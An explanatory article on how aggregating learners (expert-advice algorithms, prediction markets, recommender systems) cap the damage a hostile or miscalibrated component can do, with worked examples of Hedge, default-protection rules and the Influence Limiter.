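# Loss caps on the experts, traders and modules inside a learner

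## How a learner combines components, and what a loss cap limits

A loss cap limits the harm that one part of a learning system can do to the whole. It applies to systems that combine many sources of advice, such as a weather service that averages several models, a prediction market whose price pools its traders' bets, a website that recommends films based on its users' ratings, or a group of language-model agents that vote on an answer. Such a system is an aggregating learner, and each expert, trader, module or agent that feeds it is a component. The learner tracks how well each component has done and shifts influence towards those that have done better.

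Suppose a forecaster hears from ten sources every morning on whether the stock market will rise or fall. One source may be excellent and another may want the forecaster to lose money, but nobody tells the forecaster which is which. Can the forecaster limit the losses from the hostile source without also silencing the excellent one?

*Online Learning with an Almost Perfect Expert* (Brânzei and Peres, 2018) starts with the easiest case, in which one source never errs. The forecaster follows the majority of the sources that have made no mistake so far. Whenever the forecaster errs, at least half of those sources have erred too and are dropped, so with ten sources the forecaster makes at most three mistakes, however long the game lasts. A randomized rule lowers the expected number to 1.625. Dropping a source after one mistake is already a loss cap, and a strict one. It works because the best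 source is perfect. If that source erred once, the forecaster would drop it too. Real sources do err, so the learner has to reduce their influence gradually.

### The protocol and the update

Researchers call this problem prediction with expert advice. In each round, every component makes a forecast, and the learner combines these into its own forecast. Once the outcome is known, the components and the learner each take a loss that depends on how far off they were. The learner then adjusts the weights it gives the components before the next round.

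The theory makes no assumption about where the outcomes come from. Orabona (2019), in the textbook *Online Learning*, lets an adversary choose them. That rules out any absolute standard of success, because if all ten sources are useless, the learner will be useless too. The usual standard is therefore regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of a comparator, normally the best single component in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner's average performance catches up with the comparator's.

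An adversary can exploit a learner that picks one component to follow each round without randomizing. In Orabona's two-component example, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to whichever component the learner picked and 0 to the other. After T rounds the learner has lost T, while the better component has lost at most T/2. The learner can prevent this by spreading weight over the components, or by choosing among them at random in proportion to their weights.

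This section uses two measures of loss. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, measured in nats. If an event occurs, a forecast of 0.9 has a log loss of 0.105 nats, a forecast of 0.5 gives 0.693, a forecast of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a forecast of zero gives an infinite loss. A bounded loss, such as a count of mistakes or the distance between the forecast and the outcome, stays between 0 and 1 in every round.

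The standard way of adjusting the weights is the exponential weight update, also known as Hedge:

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1.

The learning rate η sets how sharply the learner reacts. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) explains that a very large η turns the rule into following the current leader, and that η = 1 with log loss turns it into Bayesian updating. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a component gave to the actual outcome, so e^(−loss) is that probability. Multiplying each component's weight by this probability is Bayes' rule, where the weight is the credence that the component is the right one.

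### Three rounds with three components

Suppose components A, B and C forecast rain, each starting with a weight of one third. The learner's forecast is the weighted average of theirs.

| Round | Chance of rain from A, B, C | Combined forecast | Outcome | New weights of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | rain | 0.60, 0.33, 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.66 | rain | 0.73, 0.25, 0.02 |
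| 3 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.56 | dry | 0.67, 0.29, 0.04 |

C does badly in the first two rounds, and its weight falls from a third to a fiftieth. In the third round C is right and regains a little weight, while A is wrong and loses some but stays well ahead.

Over the three rounds the learner loses 1.94 nats and A loses 1.24, so the regret is 0.70. The regret could not have exceeded ln 3, or 1.10, in any weather. The probabilities that A gave to the three outcomes multiply to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288. The same product is 0.125 for B and 0.018 for C. The learner's product is the average of these three positive numbers, so it is at least a third of the largest. The loss is the negative logarithm of the product, so the learner loses at most ln 3 more than the best component. With K components and equal starting weights the bound is ln K, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive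 Decision Making* (2023) presents as arguably the simplest result in online learning. With unequal starting weights, the learner's regret against a component with starting weight w is at most ln(1/w) nats.

The log-loss bound does not depend on the number of rounds. When losses are bounded instead, the learner's loss is typically the weighted average of the components' losses, and de Rooij and colleagues show that this adds at most η/8 per round to the regret. The total regret over T rounds is then at most ln K/η + ηT/8, or √(T ln K / 2) with the best choice of η. For ten components and a thousand rounds, that is about 34, compared with 2.3 nats under log loss. The units differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the bounded-loss figure grows with the number of rounds. This growth is a worst case. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, by Amir, Attias and colleagues,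 starts from the result that if the losses are independent random draws and one component is better than every other by a fixed average margin Δ, the best achievable regret is of order ln K/Δ, however many rounds there are.

### Weight as wealth

We can read the weights in the table as traders' wealth. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) consider a market in which every trader bets to maximize the long-run growth rate of wealth, which is known as the Kelly criterion. The learner's combined forecast is then the price that balances supply and demand, which they prove is the average of the traders' forecasts weighted by wealth.

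In the first round, A holds one third of all wealth and thinks rain is 90% likely, so it bets 0.30 on rain and 0.033 on dry weather. The combined forecast is 0.5, so each unit bet on the winning side pays back two. It rains, and A ends the round with 0.60. B bet 0.167 on rain and ends with 0.33, and C bet 0.033 on rain and ends with 0.07. These are the new weights in the table. In general, a trader with wealth w who gave the outcome probability p ends with w × p/m, where m is the market's probability for that outcome, which is Bayes' rule again.

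The regret bound follows from the fact that betting only moves money between traders, so no trader can end up with more than all of it. A trader that starts with a fraction w of the money ends with a fraction w·e^R, where R is the learner's regret against that trader. This fraction cannot exceed 1, so R cannot exceed ln(1/w).

Designers also think of weight as a cap because, like wealth, it limits how much a component can move the output. If a component with a weight of 0.07 switches its forecast from 0 to 1, the combined forecast shifts by only seven percentage points. A component that loses its bets has less to bet with, and it cannot go into debt. *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets* (Kutty and Sami, 2011) builds learning algorithms on this basis, using budgets to control the total net impact of a single identity. Honest components bet in proportion to their budgets,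 so their budgets grow exponentially in expectation, and a small starting budget does not severely limit them in the long run.

### Hostile, ignorant and miscalibrated components

A component can be bad in several ways, and the update does not treat them alike.

An ignorant component has no information. It may answer 0.5 every day, as B does above, or answer at random. It adds to the learner's loss while it holds weight, but it can't time the harm it does.

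A miscalibrated component has information but states it with the wrong confidence. If a component forecasts 99% on days when the true chance is 80%, its expected log loss is 0.93 nats a day. It would lose 0.50 by forecasting 80%, and an uninformed component that always forecasts 50% loses 0.69. So under log loss the learner comes to rank the overconfident component below the uninformed one. If loss is instead the distance between forecast and outcome, the overconfident component ranks first, with an expected loss of 0.21, compared with 0.32 for the calibrated component and 0.50 for the uninformed one. Which components a cap constrains therefore depends on the loss function as well as on the cap. An overconfident component can also limit its losses by betting less. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount has the same effect as moving one's forecast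 part of the way to the market's. At a market price of 0.5, a trader who believes 99% and stakes 60% of the Kelly amount bets exactly like one who believes 79% and stakes the full amount.

*Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies a learner with one honest component and one hostile component, which chooses its forecasts to do harm. The honest component is right with a fixed probability, say 90%. The hostile one knows each outcome in advance and decides each round whether to tell the truth or lie. Whenever a component errs, the learner halves its weight and then rescales all the weights. One effective strategy for the hostile component is to lie when it holds half the total weight and, when it holds a third, to tell the truth until an error by the honest component brings the hostile component's share back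 to a half. In the long run it lies in one round out of ten, so both components have the same error rate. The learner still loses 0.115 per round, compared with 0.10 if it listened to the honest component alone, because the hostile component errs in the rounds where it has most influence. Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that an adaptive version of the update is asymptotically optimal for the learner, so the weakness lies in the fixed halving rule and not in weighting components by their record in general.

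A learner cannot see a component's motive, and some designs make no use of it. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol for users deciding whether to deal with one another, which limits the damage from each "malicious or incompetent" user alike. Motive still matters when judging a guarantee, because a bound that holds only if bad components err at random offers little protection against one that times its errors to do the most harm.

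### Three kinds of cap

"A limit on what a component can lose" has at least three meanings. A net-loss cap limits a component's total harm minus its total benefit, counted from the start. A drawdown cap limits how much it can lose from its best point, no matter how much it earned before. An influence cap limits how far it can move any single decision.

An example shows how the three caps differ. Without one of its components, a learner would forecast 0.5 every day. That component moves the forecast by 20 percentage points every day, in the right direction for the first ten days and in the wrong direction after that. Each good day lowers the learner's loss by 0.34 nats, and each bad day raises it by 0.51. These amounts would change from day to day if the learner updated its weights, but the example keeps them fixed to simplify the arithmetic. The first two caps are 1 nat each, and the third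 is 10 percentage points.

| Cap | When it first binds | Harm possible after the ten good days |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss, 1 nat | ninth bad day | 4.4 nats |
| Drawdown, 1 nat | second bad day | 1 nat |
| Influence, 10 points | first good day | 0.22 nats a day, with no limit on the total |

Under the net-loss cap, the component can lose all 3.4 nats of credit it has built up, plus 1 nat more. This is tolerable in that the learner ends the whole period at most 1 nat worse off than if the component had never existed, but it is less tolerable if the bad days are the ones that matter. The drawdown cap ignores past credit and binds almost at once, but it would also bind on an excellent component that had two unlucky days. The influence cap reduces the component's contribution from the beginning, so each good day saves 0.18 nats instead of 0.34. Under this cap, a component that stays wrong forever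 also keeps adding to the learner's loss forever.

The choice between limiting each participant's influence and limiting net damage came up early in work on recommender systems, where the attackers are raters who push a product with false reviews. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems* (2008) contrasts its own design with a voting scheme that limits how far each participant can change the outcome. Its design limits net damage but still allows damage on any single item. This lets informative raters gain influence over time, and the system ignores less of what genuine raters know.

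### Damage and takeover cost

Two quantities are enough to compare proposals, and both have a definite value in the rain example.

Damage is the learner's loss with a component included, minus the loss of the same learner without it. With A, B and C included, the learner loses 1.94 nats over the three rounds. Without C, and with A and B starting at one half each, it loses 1.58 nats, so C's damage is 0.36 nats. The damage from B, the ignorant component, is 0.06 nats. A's damage is −0.70 nats, so A helps. Under log loss, the damage from any one component has an upper limit that depends only on its starting weight. When one attacker runs several components, the comparison has to remove all of them together, because removing only one of five identical misleading components changes the loss very little.

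Kutty and Sami measure damage slightly differently. In their setting reports arrive one after another, and they measure each component's damage by how much its own report changed the learner's score. This is easier to compute, but it can misattribute harm because a false report may do little damage when it arrives and more after honest reports follow. They need a separate argument, for a particular class of forecasting problems, to show that an attacker gains nothing by reporting first.

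Takeover cost is the extra loss the learner suffers, compared with a good component, before that component dominates. Under log loss, the wealth reading gives this amount exactly. When a component's weight has grown from w to v, the learner has lost ln(v/w) nats more than the component. A passed one half in the first round, when its weight rose from 0.33 to 0.60, and by then the learner had lost 0.59 nats more than A. For one of the ten sources in the opening case, going from a tenth to a half means an extra loss of 1.6 nats. If the learner starts newcomers at one thousandth, the extra loss rises to 6.2 nats. A newcomer that beats the combined forecast by 0.1 nats a round would then need about sixty rounds to reach one half.

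A smaller stake limits the damage a hostile component can do, but it also makes an excellent component slower to take over. Recommender systems cannot avoid this tradeoff entirely. A research summary from IGERT, a graduate training programme of the US National Science Foundation, reports a proof that any recommender algorithm robust against n fake raters must, in the worst case, discard about log n units of information from each genuine rater.

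Proposals differ over where to put the limit. One is for the learner to give each component a stake only at the start, so that the component can add to it only by winning. Another is to restore a little stake at regular intervals, as the fixed-share rule does, so that a component that has done badly can regain influence. A third is to restrict how far any component can move each decision, regardless of what it has earned, for instance by taking a median or a trimmed mean.

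## The case for a fixed starting stake

The first of these proposals, a single stake at the start, is also the simplest. Nobody has to work out which components are hostile. A hostile component may lie, conceal its motive and even know each outcome in advance, but the forecaster can still calculate, before the first round, the most it could lose by listening to that component. Under log loss, a short proof shows that a component that can lose only its starting stake needs no policing.

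### Damage and takeover cost under log loss

The averaging argument from the rain example works for any number of rounds and any starting weights. Take one component with starting weight w, and let "the rest" be the mixture that the learner would use without it. Then, for the whole sequence of outcomes,

learner's probability = w × component's probability + (1 − w) × the rest's probability.

Neither term can be negative, so the learner's probability is at least as large as each term alone. It is at least 1 − w times the rest's probability, so the component's damage, meaning the extra loss the learner takes from including it, is at most −ln(1 − w) nats. It is also at least w times the component's own probability, so the takeover cost is at most ln(1/w) nats, which is the regret bound again. In the rain example, C started with a third of the weight, so its damage could not have exceeded 0.41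 nats, and it was 0.36.

| Starting weight w | Most damage, in nats | Most takeover cost, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.9 |

Cutting the stake by a factor of ten cuts the possible damage by a factor of ten, but adds only 2.3 nats to the lead in log score that a good component needs to take over. This is because a bad component can lose its share of the weight only once, while a good component's share compounds. Suppose a component starts at 0.001 and correctly predicts every outcome with certainty, while all the others give each outcome a probability of 0.5. Its weight relative to theirs doubles every round, and since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, it holds just over half the total after ten rounds. A component that starts at one in a million needs only twenty rounds. So a designer worried about hostile components can make the starting stakes very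 small without doing much harm to the good ones.

The damage cap does not depend on the timing of an attack. Suppose a hostile component starts with a weight of 0.1. If it gives zero probability to the first outcome, the learner loses 0.105 nats at once and the component's weight drops to zero. It can also do harm slowly, by giving each outcome half the probability that the other components give it. The total damage is then 0.051 nats after one round and 0.078 after two, and it approaches 0.105 without exceeding it. Or the component can forecast well until it holds half the weight, which makes the learner 0.588 nats better off, and then give zero probability to something that happens. The learner then loses 0.693 nats, so the net damage is again 0.105. The cap therefore applies to net loss, and a trusted component that turns hostile can still cancel the gains from its earlier forecasts.

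No other rule can offer better terms than these. If one component is certain of rain and another is certain of dry weather, the learner must divide a total probability of 1 between the two outcomes. Giving 0.99 to rain limits its loss to the first component to 0.010 nats, but leaves only 0.01 for dry weather, so it risks losing 4.6 nats to the second. Koolen, in *The Pareto Regret Frontier*, notes that in certain log-loss games every optimal tradeoff of this kind comes from a Bayesian mixture with some choice of starting weights.

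The same two quantities appear in the budget-based market of Kutty and Sami. Each component has a reputation r, which can be any number, and an influence y = eʳ/(1 + eʳ), which lies between 0 and 1. Its budget is ln(1 + eʳ), or −ln(1 − y). After each outcome, the learner changes r by an amount that depends on how much the component's report improved the forecast. Kutty and Sami prove that a component's net damage never exceeds a constant times its starting budget, even if an attacker can see earlier honest reports and spend many rounds building a reputation to use later. For an honest component, they bound the information the learner wastes by an expression that grows with ln(1/y).

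The constants in Kutty and Sami's version make it less favourable to good components than the table suggests. Take one unit to be the most that any single report can gain or lose. Even in the most favourable case they allow, a component with a starting influence of 0.01 can do up to 0.08 units of damage, while the bound on information wasted from an honest component with the same influence is about 164 units. About 66 of those units are fixed, so a larger starting stake would not reduce them. These are worst-case limits, and an honest component may lose much less, but the guarantee against harm is far tighter than the guarantee against wasted information.

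### What changes when losses are bounded

Many learners count mistakes instead of measuring log loss, and for them the argument needs an extra step. We treat e^(−η × total loss) as though it were a component's probability for the whole sequence. We then average these numbers using the starting weights, take minus the logarithm, and divide by η to get the mix loss. By the same reasoning, including a component with starting weight w raises the mix loss by at most −ln(1 − w)/η.

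The learner's actual loss is never below the mix loss, and it exceeds it by at most the η/8 a round already mentioned. Over T rounds the two caps therefore become

damage ≤ −ln(1 − w)/η + ηT/8

takeover cost ≤ ln(1/w)/η + ηT/8.

With ten equally weighted components and 10,000 rounds, the usual learning rate is about 0.043. The damage cap is then about 2.5 plus 54 mistakes, and the takeover cap is 54 plus 54.

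The 2.5 is the part that depends on the component's stake. If one component is wrong in every round while the other nine are right, its weight shrinks by about 4% a round, and it adds roughly 2.5 mistakes to the learner's total over 10,000 rounds. A smaller stake would reduce this almost in proportion, as under log loss.

The 54 has a different source. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (Gofer and Gilboa, 2020) uses an analysis in which the learner's excess over the mix loss in each round is η/2 times the variance of the components' losses, with the components weighted roughly as the learner weights them. This term measures how much the components' losses differ, whatever the reason, so it is zero when they all lose the same amount. Losses between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, which gives the η/8.

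A learner can lose more than either of its components even when both are honest. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) describes two components that take turns being right, the first in odd rounds and the second in even rounds. With a learning rate of 0.043, the learner starts with half its weight on each. After the first component is right, its share rises to 0.511, but it is wrong in the next round, so the learner loses 0.511 instead of 0.5. The weights then return to equality. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner loses 5,054 while each component loses exactly 5,000. The extra 54 comes from the learner reacting to meaningless differences between the components.

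*Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (2015) proves that, for any algorithm, some sequence of losses forces regret of order √(T ln K) when the number of components K and the number of rounds T are large, with the same leading constant as the usual upper bound.

A hostile component can add to the disagreement, but only while it keeps its weight. If it holds a tenth of the weight and contradicts nine components that agree with one another, the variance is 0.09, about a third of the maximum. To keep that tenth, it has to be right about as often as they are. The hostile component studied by Bayraktar and colleagues did this. Their halving rule corresponds to a learning rate of 0.69, which allows up to 0.087 extra mistakes a round, and the hostile component caused 0.015. A learning rate of 0.043 would have allowed at most 0.005. The learner therefore limits the size of this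 term through its choice of learning rate.

### Protecting one trusted default

So far every component has had the same starting weight. Often the learner's users already trust one component, such as the forecasting system a weather service has used for years, and want to try others without risking much. A natural way to do this is to give the trusted component nearly all of the starting weight.

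Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values*, treat unequal starting weights as the general case. They call −ln w the complexity of a component with starting weight w, so a component the learner has less reason to believe in counts as more complex and needs a better record to win. With infinitely many components, the weights must be unequal, because equal positive weights would add up to more than 1. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, and the tenth component then has a takeover cost of 6.9 nats.

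Under log loss, a large starting stake is enough to protect the default. If the default starts at 0.99, the learner never falls more than 0.010 nats behind it. With bounded losses and the Hedge update, the guarantee also depends on the learning rate, and Koolen points out that each starting stake calls for a different one. Suppose the default starts at 0.99 and a challenger at 0.01, for 10,000 rounds. A learning rate that suits the default guarantees regret of at most about 7 to the default but only about 1,630 to the challenger. A learning rate that suits the challenger guarantees at most 152 to the challenger but 76 to the default. Nearly all of that 76 comes from the disagreement term, which the default's large stake does not reduce.

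Koolen credits Hutter and Poland with a way around the tuning problem. Their two-stage rule adds random noise to the components' scores and follows the component with the best resulting score. According to Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, the learner's regret to every component at once is then at most of order √(T ln(1/w)).

Even-Dar and colleagues ask for a stronger guarantee, that regret to the default does not grow with the number of rounds. They first show that the familiar methods cannot achieve this. Hedge belongs to a class of rules that, with two components, set the weights using only the difference between the components' total scores. For every rule in this class, the regret to the best component times the regret to the average of the components is at least of order T in the worst case.

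The proof uses two sequences. In the first, one component is always right, and the learner takes ρ rounds to raise its weight on that component from a half to two thirds, losing at least ρ/3 along the way. In at least one of those rounds, the weight must rise by at least 1/(6ρ). The second sequence leads up to that round and then alternates which component is right, so that the learner repeatedly shifts its weight by at least that much in the wrong direction and loses about T/(12ρ) in all. A learner that reacts faster therefore does better on the first sequence but worse on the second.

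Their first solution, Phased Aggression, combines the default with any ordinary learner whose regret is at most some number R. At the start, the ordinary learner gets a share of 1/R and the default gets the rest. Whenever the best component pulls ahead of the default by 2R, the share doubles and the ordinary learner restarts. In the first phase, the combination can fall behind the default by at most 1. If that phase ends, the combination has gained at least 1 on the default, and in the second phase it can lose at most 2. The possible loss doubles each time the share does, but earlier gains cover all but 1 of it, so the combination never falls more than 1 behind the default.

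This protection greatly raises the upper bound on regret to the best component. With ten components and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 107 for the ordinary learner and about 1,660 under Phased Aggression.

The second solution needs no restarts. *Exploiting easy data in online optimization* (Sani, Neu and Lazaric, 2014) develops it into a general method. The default's weight stays at 1 − η. The challenger's weight starts at η, and after each round the learner multiplies it by 1 + η × (default's loss − challenger's loss). The learner follows each with a probability proportional to its weight.

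The guarantee follows from bounds on the total weight, which starts at 1. Suppose the challenger holds a share s of the total and beats the default by δ in some round, where δ is negative if it does worse. On average the learner beats the default by sδ, and the total weight is multiplied by 1 + ηsδ, which is at most e^(ηsδ). After all the rounds, the logarithm of the total weight is at most η times the learner's overall lead over the default. But the total can never fall below the default's weight of 1 − η. So the learner can fall at most −ln(1 − η)/η behind, which is about 1 when η is small and 1.39 at the maximum η of one half.

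This is the log-loss argument without the disagreement term. That term disappears because the rule scores the challenger by its lead over the default, and the default's lead over itself is zero. If the two components take turns being right, the learner may still drift away from the better choice between rounds, but the challenger's small weight limits how much the learner can lose relative to the default this way.

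With Sani and colleagues' recommended settings, and a default that might lose up to 10,000, η is about 0.015. The learner then loses at most about 1 more than the default and at most 607 more than the challenger. The default may itself be a learning algorithm that changes over time. A firm could therefore run a new method alongside its existing one, knowing that this would add about one mistake at worst. The recommended η depends on an upper limit on the default's total loss, which Sani and colleagues admit is rarely available, so they also give a version that adjusts the rate as it goes. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) uses a single algorithm to pursue the same two aims, near-constant regret to a safe comparator and low regret to the best component.

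### How much protection costs

For two components and a known number of rounds, Koolen worked out exactly which pairs of regrets a learner can guarantee. In a single round where one component is right and the other wrong, a learner that puts probability p on the challenger risks a regret of p to the default and 1 − p to the challenger. So the best pairs for one round lie on a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). For two rounds they lie on a bent line with corners at (0, 2), (½, ½) and (2, 0), and for three rounds the corners are (0, 3), (¼, 1¼), (1¼, ¼) and (3, 0). Apart from the two end points, each corner is the midpoint between two neighbouring corners of the previous line.

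As the number of rounds grows, the line approaches a smooth curve. The two regrets on it are √T × f(u) and √T × f(−u), where u can be any number and

f(u) = u × erf(√2 u) + e^(−2u²)/√(2π) + u.

Here erf is the error function from statistics. For 10,000 rounds the formula gives pairs such as these:

| Regret to the default | Least possible regret to the challenger |
|---|---|
| 40 | 40 |
| 8.3 | 108 |
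| 0.85 | 201 |
| 0.04 | 300 |

As in the log-loss table, the tradeoff is asymmetric. Reducing the regret to the default from 40 to under 1 multiplies the regret to the challenger by only five. Sani and colleagues' rule, with regret of up to 1.39 to the default and 607 to the challenger, is some way from this frontier. With the same 1.39 limit, a learner could in principle keep the regret to the challenger to about 180.

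If the regret to the default must be exactly zero, the regret to the challenger can be as large as the number of rounds. The learner cannot put any weight on the challenger in any round, because the challenger might be wrong in that round and never right afterwards. The cap therefore has to allow some loss for the learner to learn anything.

Koolen also compares the frontier with the guarantees available from starting weights alone. If two components start with weights w and 1 − w, a learner can guarantee regrets of at most √(T ln(1/w)) to the first and √(T ln(1/(1 − w))) to the second, and no smaller constant inside the square root works for every w. With equal weights and 10,000 rounds, both bounds are 83, although 40 is possible. If the learner accepts a regret of 201 to the challenger, its bound for the default is about 13, although 0.85 is possible. For mistake-counting losses, then,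 choosing a starting stake is a sound but not the most efficient way to get some protection.

To keep its regret to the default constant over T rounds, a learner has to let its regret to the best component grow a little faster than √T. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that any learner whose regret to the best component is of order √T must, in the worst case, have regret of order √T to the default. Koolen's curve is consistent with this, since holding the regret to the default at 1 over longer periods means moving slowly outwards along the curve.

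The learner can protect only one default in this way. If it guaranteed constant regret to each of two different components, it would have constant regret to the better of the two, which Even-Dar and colleagues note is ruled out by the ordinary √T lower bound. It can protect a fixed mixture of several components, but the choice of mixture matters. If one of ten components always errs, the average over all ten is a worse standard than the average over the other nine, so a guarantee of matching it is weaker. Even-Dar and colleagues also give a rule with no regret at all to the worst component. That guarantee would be of little use to a learner with even one hostile component, since the worst component may be wrong every time.

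### When the learner sees only the result of its own choice

A weather service can score all its models each day, including the ones it ignored, but a website that recommends one film learns only whether the user liked that film. Researchers call the website's kind of feedback bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. With bandit feedback, a learner that protects a default must risk much larger losses relative to its other options than it would if it could score them all.

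Lattimore proves that if a learner's worst-case regret to one of K actions over T rounds is B, then its worst-case regret to some other action is at least of order TK/B. With two actions, the product of the two regrets is at least of order T. Treating both actions alike gives each a regret of about √T, the usual worst-case rate. But reducing the regret to one action to a constant makes the regret to the other grow in proportion to T, as it would if the learner never tried that action.

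The reason is that the learner now has to risk losses to get information. Suppose the default is better than the alternative by a margin ε. To find this out, the learner has to try the alternative about 1/ε² times, losing ε each time, for a total loss of about 1/ε. A learner that is allowed to lose only B on such tries cannot detect margins much smaller than 1/B. If the alternative is in fact better by 1/B, the learner will not notice, and over T rounds it loses T/B by staying with the default. For 10,000 rounds and a B of 10, that is about 1,000. With full feedback, the learner could have watched the alternative for any number of rounds without following it.

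Lattimore also gives a learner that matches the lower bound up to a constant factor when rewards are random, so the tradeoff is not a weakness of known methods. He calls the results "elegant, but disappointing".

His lower bound assumes that the default is a single action. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows that the learner can do better if the default is a random mixture that plays every action with probability at least δ. The learner can then keep its regret to the default to at most 1, while its regret to the best action is of order √T/δ, apart from logarithmic factors. The method, a version of Phased Aggression, works because the default already tries every action now and then, so the learner collects information while following it. The paper also proves that some dependence on δ is unavoidable, with regret to the best action of at least about √(T/δ)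 over long periods.

Müller and colleagues mainly apply their method to games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. With their method, the player's expected loss is at most about one unit against any opponent, and the winnings against one who always plays rock grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

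Many real systems fall between the two kinds of feedback. Gofer and Gilboa study learners that see the loss of their own choice and a lower limit on each of the other losses. For example, a stock trader knows from market prices the minimum a large trade would have cost, but not how far the trade would have moved the price. They also cover the case where the learner sees some of the other losses in full. With ten components treated alike, their regret bound is about 3.3 times larger when the learner sees none of the other losses than when it sees them all, and about 2.4 times larger when it sees half.

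### When the hostile component starts with most of the weight

All of these guarantees depend on the starting weights, which the learner assigns before any component has a record. A component that starts with 0.001 of the weight can do at most 0.001 nats of damage. The cap is 2.3 nats for one that starts with 0.9 and 6.9 for one that starts with 0.999. In the last case the honest components start with only 0.001 between them, so they need to gain 6.9 nats to take control, as any component starting at 0.001 would. As the hostile component's starting share approaches 1, the damage cap rises without limit.

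Protecting a default makes this worse if the default is the hostile component, because the learner is then guaranteed to do nearly as well as a component that works against it. Under Sani and colleagues' rule, with a horizon of 10,000 rounds and a default that was wrong in every round, the learner would make about 280 mistakes before a challenger that was always right had taken over. With bandit feedback and constant regret to a single default action, the challenger may never take over, and the learner could keep losing for all 10,000 rounds.

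If the learner gives every newcomer the same small stake, an attacker with enough fake identities can hold most of the weight before the first forecast.

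## Dividing a limited budget among many or unknown participants

Even if each participant's cap is small, the total harm can be large. If each account on a film website can do at most 0.001 units of harm, a million hostile accounts can together do 1,000 units. To limit the total, the designer needs caps whose sum stays acceptable however many participants arrive.

A designer can decide how many hostile participants the system must withstand and give each an equal share of the total allowed loss. The Influence Limiter, an algorithm for recommender systems, does this. The shares can also shrink from one participant to the next, like the starting weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on described earlier. Logical induction, a theory of mathematical reasoning, uses shrinking shares.

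### The Influence Limiter

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes the Influence Limiter, which Resnick and Sami first published in 2007. By then businesses could buy favourable votes on Digg, a website that ranked news stories, and on many sites one person could easily open any number of accounts.

The algorithm runs separately for each user who receives recommendations. Suppose the website is predicting whether one user, Ana, will like a film, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Other people's ratings of the film arrive one at a time, and each can move the prediction. The system records the prediction before and after each rating. Once Ana has rated the film herself, the system calculates whether each earlier rating moved the prediction closer to her verdict or further away, then adds any improvement to that rater's credit and subtracts any harm. Every rater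 starts with a credit of c/n, where the designer chooses c and n. On the next film, the system limits how far each rater can move the prediction, so that the worst possible harm is no more than the rater's current credit.

Suppose we measure error by the squared distance between the prediction and Ana's verdict, which never exceeds 1. A simple way to enforce the limit is to move the prediction only a fraction of the way to where the rating would take it. The fraction equals the rater's credit, capped at 1. For example, suppose the prediction is 0.5 and a favourable rating would take it to 0.9. A rater with full influence who is right cuts the error from 0.25 to 0.01. A newcomer with a credit of 0.001 moves the prediction only to 0.5004. If Ana likes the film, the error falls by 0.0004 and the newcomer's credit rises to 0.0014. If she dislikes it, the credit drops to 0.0006. While the credit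 is small, each success multiplies it by about 1.4 and each failure by about 0.6.

The credit can never fall below zero, because no single rating can do more harm than the rater's credit at the time. Since the credit is c/n plus all past benefit minus all past harm, a rater's total harm can exceed total benefit by at most c/n. An attacker with n accounts can therefore do at most c units of net damage, summed over all films. Resnick and Sami call a recommender with this property (n, c)-robust. The guarantee holds however many raters are dishonest, under some technical conditions on the attack. It covers only the immediate effect of each rating, as does Kutty and Sami's measure of damage.

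The limit of c applies only to Ana's recommendations. Raters have to build up credit separately with every other user, unless several users receive identical recommendations and the system treats them as one. Resnick and Sami leave open the question of how to combine evidence from different users safely.

### Why copying earns nothing

Many recommenders compare finished lists of ratings and give more weight to people whose lists resemble the user's. An attacker can exploit this by copying the ratings of someone whose tastes are similar to the user's and adding a false rating for the product the attacker wants to sell. If a thousand fake accounts do the same, the recommender gives more weight to all of them.

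The Influence Limiter rewards only changes to the prediction. If the prediction already reflects a rating, repeating that rating earns nothing, so a thousand fake accounts cannot each collect the full reward for the same correct guess. Praising well-known favourites also earns very little. If the prediction is already 0.95 and Ana likes the film, the squared error is 0.0025, so pushing the prediction higher can earn at most that much.

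When the original rater is new, their rating moves the prediction only slightly, so a copier can earn a little credit by pushing it further in the right direction. This also improves Ana's recommendation, so the cap on net damage still holds.

According to Resnick and Sami, a rater who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly, since credit comes only from making predictions more accurate. But an honest rater who knows a lot about films, and usually rates them after others have said the same thing, gets no more credit than someone who copies earlier ratings.

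### What honest raters lose

The system cannot tell at first which newcomers are honest, so it has to ignore most of what they contribute. Resnick and Sami prove that the information it discards from each honest rater is at most of order log(n/c). The table shows the film example for a rater who is always right, with c = 1.

| Fake accounts to withstand, n | Starting credit, c/n | ln(n/c) | Correct ratings needed for full influence | Improvement Ana misses meanwhile |
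|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 22 | 4.2 units |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 43 | 9.1 units |

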